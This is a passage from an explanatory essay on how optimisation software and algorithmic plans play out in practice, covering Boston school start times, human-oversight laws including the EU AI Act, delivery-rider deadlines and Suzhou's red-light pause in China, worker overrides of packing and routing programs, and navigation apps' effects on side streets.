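The objectors still had a valid concern that the fairness figures didn't measure. The NAACP, a civil rights group, opposed the plan because parents in low-wage jobs often can't rearrange their hours around a school day that ends before 2 p.m., or pay for care afterwards. Even when good starting times are shared equally, changing the timetable is harder for these families. The team could have added a constraint to address this. Ito mentions limiting the earliest finishing times, and Wu wanted no school to move by more than an hour in a year. The Regulatory Review suggests that more families might have accepted a more stable timetable, though it acknowledges that such a timetable would have been less equitable. It also criticizes the lack of a procedure for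 families to challenge their individual results.

Boston kept the optimized bus routes, which cut the number of routes by about 50 and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. It gave up as much as $15 million in further savings when it dropped the new times.

### Legal duties of human oversight

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee an automated system or approve its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. The requirement then makes a flawed system look safe, and moves the blame from the officials who bought it and the company that built it to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed form of oversight works before they rely on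 it.

The physicists who missed the wrong margins show how this could happen. If a patient received too little radiation, the record would contain a physicist's signature, and an inquiry could blame that physicist for missing a fault that was barely visible on the screen. The signature would be real evidence that the check failed, but the easier fix would be to add a default margin to the entry form.

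Defenders of oversight duties can reply that a check that catches only 38% of faulty plans is better than none. A legal duty can also give reviewers grounds to demand more time or better information. This reply is persuasive when the law specifies what reviewers must have, but much less so when it requires only a human signature, because an organization can then comply without stopping any faulty plans. Planting faults in plans is one way to provide the evidence Green demands, at least where an organization reviews many similar plans.

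The European Union's AI Act is more specific than most such laws. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the systems' output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these articles cover three of the four conditions for effective approval, but neither sets a minimum time for review or requires anyone to measure how many faults the reviewers catch.

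Many plan-only optimizers probably fall outside these duties. Radiotherapy planning software that uses AI probably counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, but a program that draws up bus timetables may not be high-risk, or may not meet the Act's definition of AI. The Act originally scheduled most high-risk duties, including oversight, to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

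## What happens when people carry out the plan

Even careful reviewers see a plan only before anyone acts on it. The people who then carry it out may take risks to keep up with it, or change it in ways that make it worse. A plan that is good for one person can also do harm when thousands of people follow similar plans.

### Delivery times that became deadlines

China has more than 10 million delivery riders, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). When a customer orders a meal through a platform such as Meituan or Taobao Flash, a program finds a rider and calculates how long the delivery should take. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that the clock starts when the rider accepts the order and that the platform penalizes riders who run out of time, which makes the predicted time a deadline.

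Riders can't control much of what uses up their delivery time. One told Seow and Zhang (2021) that this time included the cooking, and that the system made it hard to turn down orders from slow restaurants. Platforms also consider a rider's past rejections when they assign orders, according to *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China*. Some housing compounds barred scooters, and a rider in Tianjin told Xinhua that walking in and out took at least 20 minutes.

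iChongqing cites an industry white paper that puts late fines at 7% to 15% of riders' monthly income. At the average income of 7,700 yuan that Seow and Zhang reported, that would be about 540 to 1,160 yuan a month.

Karnofsky's case for tools relies on a user who is free to reject the plan. Drivers using Google Maps have that freedom, since they usually lose a few minutes at most by ignoring a route. Riders are less free because they lose pay if they ignore the countdown.

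Penalties can also hide a bad plan. In Louisville, unrealistic stop times led to late buses, which everyone could see. A rider who has too little time can run red lights to arrive on time and avoid a penalty, and the platform's records then make the deadline look reasonable.

### How speeding can shorten the next deadline

Suppose a platform sets each deadline at the average time of recent trips over the same distance. This can produce dangerous deadlines without anyone at the platform choosing them. When riders obey every traffic rule, half the trips take 26 minutes and half take 34, so the deadline is 30 minutes. Riders on the slow trips start running red lights to meet it. The average falls to 28, which becomes the new deadline, then to 27, and so on towards 26. If riders can save at most five minutes by breaking the rules, the deadline settles at 27.5 minutes. The slow trips then take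 29 minutes, so they are still late.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much this has happened in China, because competition also shortens deadlines. Xinhua's *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026) reports that a manager at Taobao Flash argued for a minimum time per order, so that platforms don't keep cutting it to compete. Huanqiu's *中物联2026即时物流报告* describes an industry report that says Taobao Flash cut its average delivery time by five minutes. The industry report credits better planning and quicker entry to buildings, among other things, so the riders may not have ridden faster. But if the platform shortens deadlines by every minute saved, riders are under as much pressure as before.

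### What the accident figures show

Police in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, counted 65,300 traffic violations and more than 6,800 accidents among the city's 65,000 to 70,000 food delivery riders in the first half of 2026, according to CCTV News' *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026). That is about one accident for every ten riders. The figures don't show how many of the accidents deadlines caused, because there is no comparison with people who ride as much without deadlines.

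*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving professional delivery e-bike riders* (2026) compares delivery riders with other e-bike riders. Speeding and distraction were more common in the delivery riders' crashes. This fits the idea that deadlines make riding more dangerous, although the crash data come from news reports, which have the same weaknesses as those in the navigation study.

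One delivery rider said that more than half of all orders would be late if he never ran a red light, according to China Media Group's *全国首创！江苏苏州外卖骑手等红灯不计入配送时间* (2026). Others told CCTV News that they had always waited at red lights, even when it made them late.

### What regulators and platforms changed

Meituan promised in December 2024 to replace late fines with a points system by the end of 2025, as TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024) reported. A rider told China Daily that the penalties ended in early 2026, and that the system now gives him six or seven orders at a time instead of up to 12. But in July 2026, another rider told China Media Group that platforms still assess the on-time rate of each area and delivery station, and that missing the target can reduce riders' income.

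National guidelines published in April 2026 require platforms to hear from unions and workers' representatives when they change the rules on assigning orders, setting prices and estimating delivery times. Since July, an occupational injury scheme has covered platform workers across the country at no cost to them. The scheme relieves riders of part of the cost of an accident, but it doesn't make accidents less likely.

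On 31 July, Suzhou began a trial of the "red-light pause" at 1,100 junctions. The traffic police share live signal data with the platform, and the app extends a rider's deadline by the time spent waiting at red lights. Since 2022, Meituan had allowed for an estimated wait based on past trips. With an estimate, riders who meet more red lights than usual get too little time, and they have the strongest reason to run one.

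Two weeks later, Meituan, Taobao Flash and JD agreed to introduce the pause in Beijing. They also promised riders more time in bad weather and no loss of service points when a restaurant is slow. According to a Tianjin rider in Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), orders with a normal limit of 30 minutes got about 50 in heavy rain. It matters that all three platforms act together because, as CCTV News points out, a platform that alone gives riders more time could lose out to faster competitors.

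The platforms also agreed to assume an average speed of no more than 15 kilometres an hour for electric bikes, according to Beijing News' *美团、淘宝闪购、京东外卖将率先集中在京落地“红灯停表* (2026). This could stop the spiral in the example above, because a three-kilometre ride would always count as at least 12 minutes, however fast riders had covered it before. Some cities are trying a minimum of 30 minutes for every delivery, which would have a similar effect.

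The early results are modest. Xinhua reported that between 13 August and 5 November, Meituan's pause added an average of 45 seconds to each of 4.24 million orders in Beijing. The manager of one Suzhou station said red-light running there had fallen by 20.9% from the month before, according to Ziniu News' *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天，闯红灯率显著下降* (2026). The Suzhou figure is weak evidence because it covers one station for 20 days with no comparison group, and the manager gave it at an event held by Meituan. It also doesn't show whether accidents fell.

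The pause works only when riders use the platform's own navigation. Some experienced riders know the streets and rarely turn it on, so they usually get no extra time. Meituan says that without a planned route, the system can't always detect whether a rider at a junction is waiting for the light.

### When workers change the plan

Packing workers at the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, get instructions from a program designed to fill each box as fully as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box. Some had information the program lacked, and a better solution. Others couldn't pack the box exactly as instructed, or didn't want to.

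The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and used it to adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. Over two weeks in 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new program. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages the model had picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%. A plan that people will follow can therefore work better than one that looks more efficient on paper. The experiment doesn't show that the workers had been right to switch boxes, because the model predicted what they would do whether or not they had a good reason.

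Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested how overriding a program's recommendations affects profit. At a car parts retailer, a program recommended which products to remove from stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each product, the retailer randomly chose 15% of the stores to follow the program and left the decision to the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, probably because past sales are a poor guide to a new product, which makes merchants' knowledge of the market more useful.

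Banning overrides would have lost the gains on growing products. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested a more selective rule for prices in an experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries. An algorithm predicted which of the managers' price changes would do worst, and the company blocked some of those, which improved results on average. The finding applies only to the changes predicted to do worst, so it isn't evidence against managers' price changes in general.

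### Couriers who prefer the nearest stop

Drivers change delivery routes much more often than packers change boxes. Li and Phillips (2018) studied a year of deliveries by a soft drink company in Mexico and the United States and found that 75% did not follow the planned order. Crews with more customers to visit were more likely to change the route and to lengthen it.

In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) used records of 1.4 million parcels in Shanghai. They predicted travel times between stops and used them to calculate the fastest route through the stops remaining after each delivery. They then compared the first stop on that route with the one the courier chose. The stops matched 47% of the time overall, 65% when two parcels were left, and less than 30% when 14 or more were left.

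Couriers strongly preferred nearby stops, which can make the whole route longer. Suppose a courier has stops 2 minutes east, 3 minutes west and 9 minutes east on the same street. Always going to the nearest remaining stop takes 2 + 5 + 12 = 19 minutes. Going west first takes 3 + 5 + 7 = 15. In Shanghai, the couriers' routes had predicted travel times a median of 54% longer than the calculated best.

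That figure probably overstates how much time the couriers' choices added. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul don't know what directions the couriers saw, so many couriers may never have rejected a better route. The calculation also ignores when customers are in, although a courier who reaches an office after it closes has to come back. The route with the lowest predicted time is also likely to take longer than predicted, because of the optimizer's curse. However, the couriers' actual times were also about 50% longer than the calculated best, so there is little sign that they knew of faster streets.

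All these studies measure time or money, so they can't show how often an override harms someone else, as the added bus stops did in Louisville.

### Routes that are each best for one driver

Gwern described how routes that make sense for each driver can slow everyone down, and two roads are enough for this to happen. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour make the same trip and can take either a main road or a side street. The main road takes 20 minutes when nobody uses the side street. The side street takes 12 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. It rejoins the main road at a busy junction, where every 200 cars from the side street add a minute to the trip for drivers on the main road.

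| Cars on the side street | Side street (minutes) | Main road (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 15 | 21.5 | 19.6 |
| 600 | 18 | 23 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 25 | 22.0 |

The side street is faster in every row, so a program that gives each driver the fastest route sends all 1,000 down it. Everyone then takes 22 minutes, two more than if the street had been closed. No single driver can save time by returning to the main road, because that would take 25 minutes.

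The average travel time is lowest with 300 cars on the side street. But the program would then have to keep 700 drivers on a road that takes six and a half minutes longer, and a competitor's app could offer them the side street. These averages also leave out the effect on residents of the side street, who have up to 1,000 cars an hour passing their homes.

### What navigation apps do to other people

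The Los Angeles Times' *New traffic apps may be pushing cars into residential areas* (2015) reports that more than 150 cars passed along one residential street in Sherman Oaks, a Los Angeles neighbourhood, in less than an hour on a Monday morning. Residents blamed apps such as Waze, but there was no earlier count from before the apps for comparison. City Monitor reports that traffic on London's minor roads rose from 6.6 billion vehicle miles in 2009 to 10.4 billion in 2019, while motorway traffic stayed about the same. Navigation apps spread during those years, but so did other things that could put more cars on minor roads, so the figures can't show how much of the rise the apps caused.

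According to SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, researchers at the University of St. Gallen found 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023 in which English-language news articles and internet posts blamed navigation systems for harm to other people. Half of the traffic disruptions were jams, and a third involved heavy vehicles, often on roads not built for them. Towns usually responded by closing a street or banning a turn, which tended to move the cars to the next neighbourhood.

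*Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) simulated traffic in three cities and varied the share of drivers who followed a navigation service. When most drivers followed the service, they used fewer different roads. This is consistent with the complaints about side streets, because an app can send drivers off the main road and still send them all down the same shortcut.

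*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports the best measurement, from an experiment that Google ran in ten American cities. Google picked about 100 congested stretches of road in each city. For six months, it alternated between days of normal routing and days when it steered drivers away from those stretches if another route took about as long. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches and by 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that received the extra cars.

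On a 20-minute drive, 0.35% is about four seconds. The result still matters because it shows that routes chosen for one driver at a time can be improved with almost no downside for the drivers. It doesn't measure how much congestion apps cause overall, which would require comparing days with and without them. Arora and Kreidieh also give no figures for noise or crashes on the roads that became busier.

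A French decree of August 2022 aims to avoid encouraging heavy through traffic on secondary roads, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*. The St. Gallen researchers suggest telling drivers how a route affects others and letting them choose. In the two-road example, this would depend on 700 of the 1,000 drivers volunteering for a slower trip.

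### Learning from departures

When people depart from a plan, they may reveal information the program lacks. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe how DHL uses couriers' past routes to work out which moves between stops are possible. One team in an Amazon contest added constraints learned from drivers' routes. If couriers never go directly between two neighbouring addresses, there may be a wall between them, and a new constraint keeps that move out of every later plan. People may also follow a plan more willingly if they have had a say in it. In a vending machine experiment that Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite, workers followed a program's recommendations more often once it took their beliefs into account.

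However, any program that learns from what people do, as the airline program Flyways does, can also learn their mistakes. If it copied the Shanghai couriers, it might start sending everyone to the nearest stop first. If it learned from the times of riders who run red lights, its plans would assume that they'll do so again. Recording the reason for each departure from the plan, as Flyways does for rejected routes, helps to distinguish a habit from an obstacle such as a locked gate, which justifies a new constraint. Someone also has to act on the reasons. According to Ziniu News, Meituan's riders first suggested extra time for red lights in 2022, and Meituan introduced an estimate that year but didn't replace it with a measured wait until 2026.

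Limiting penalties can improve the platform's data as well as protect workers. If riders aren't penalized for being late, they can stop at red lights and arrive late, and the platform can see from its records that the deadline was too short.
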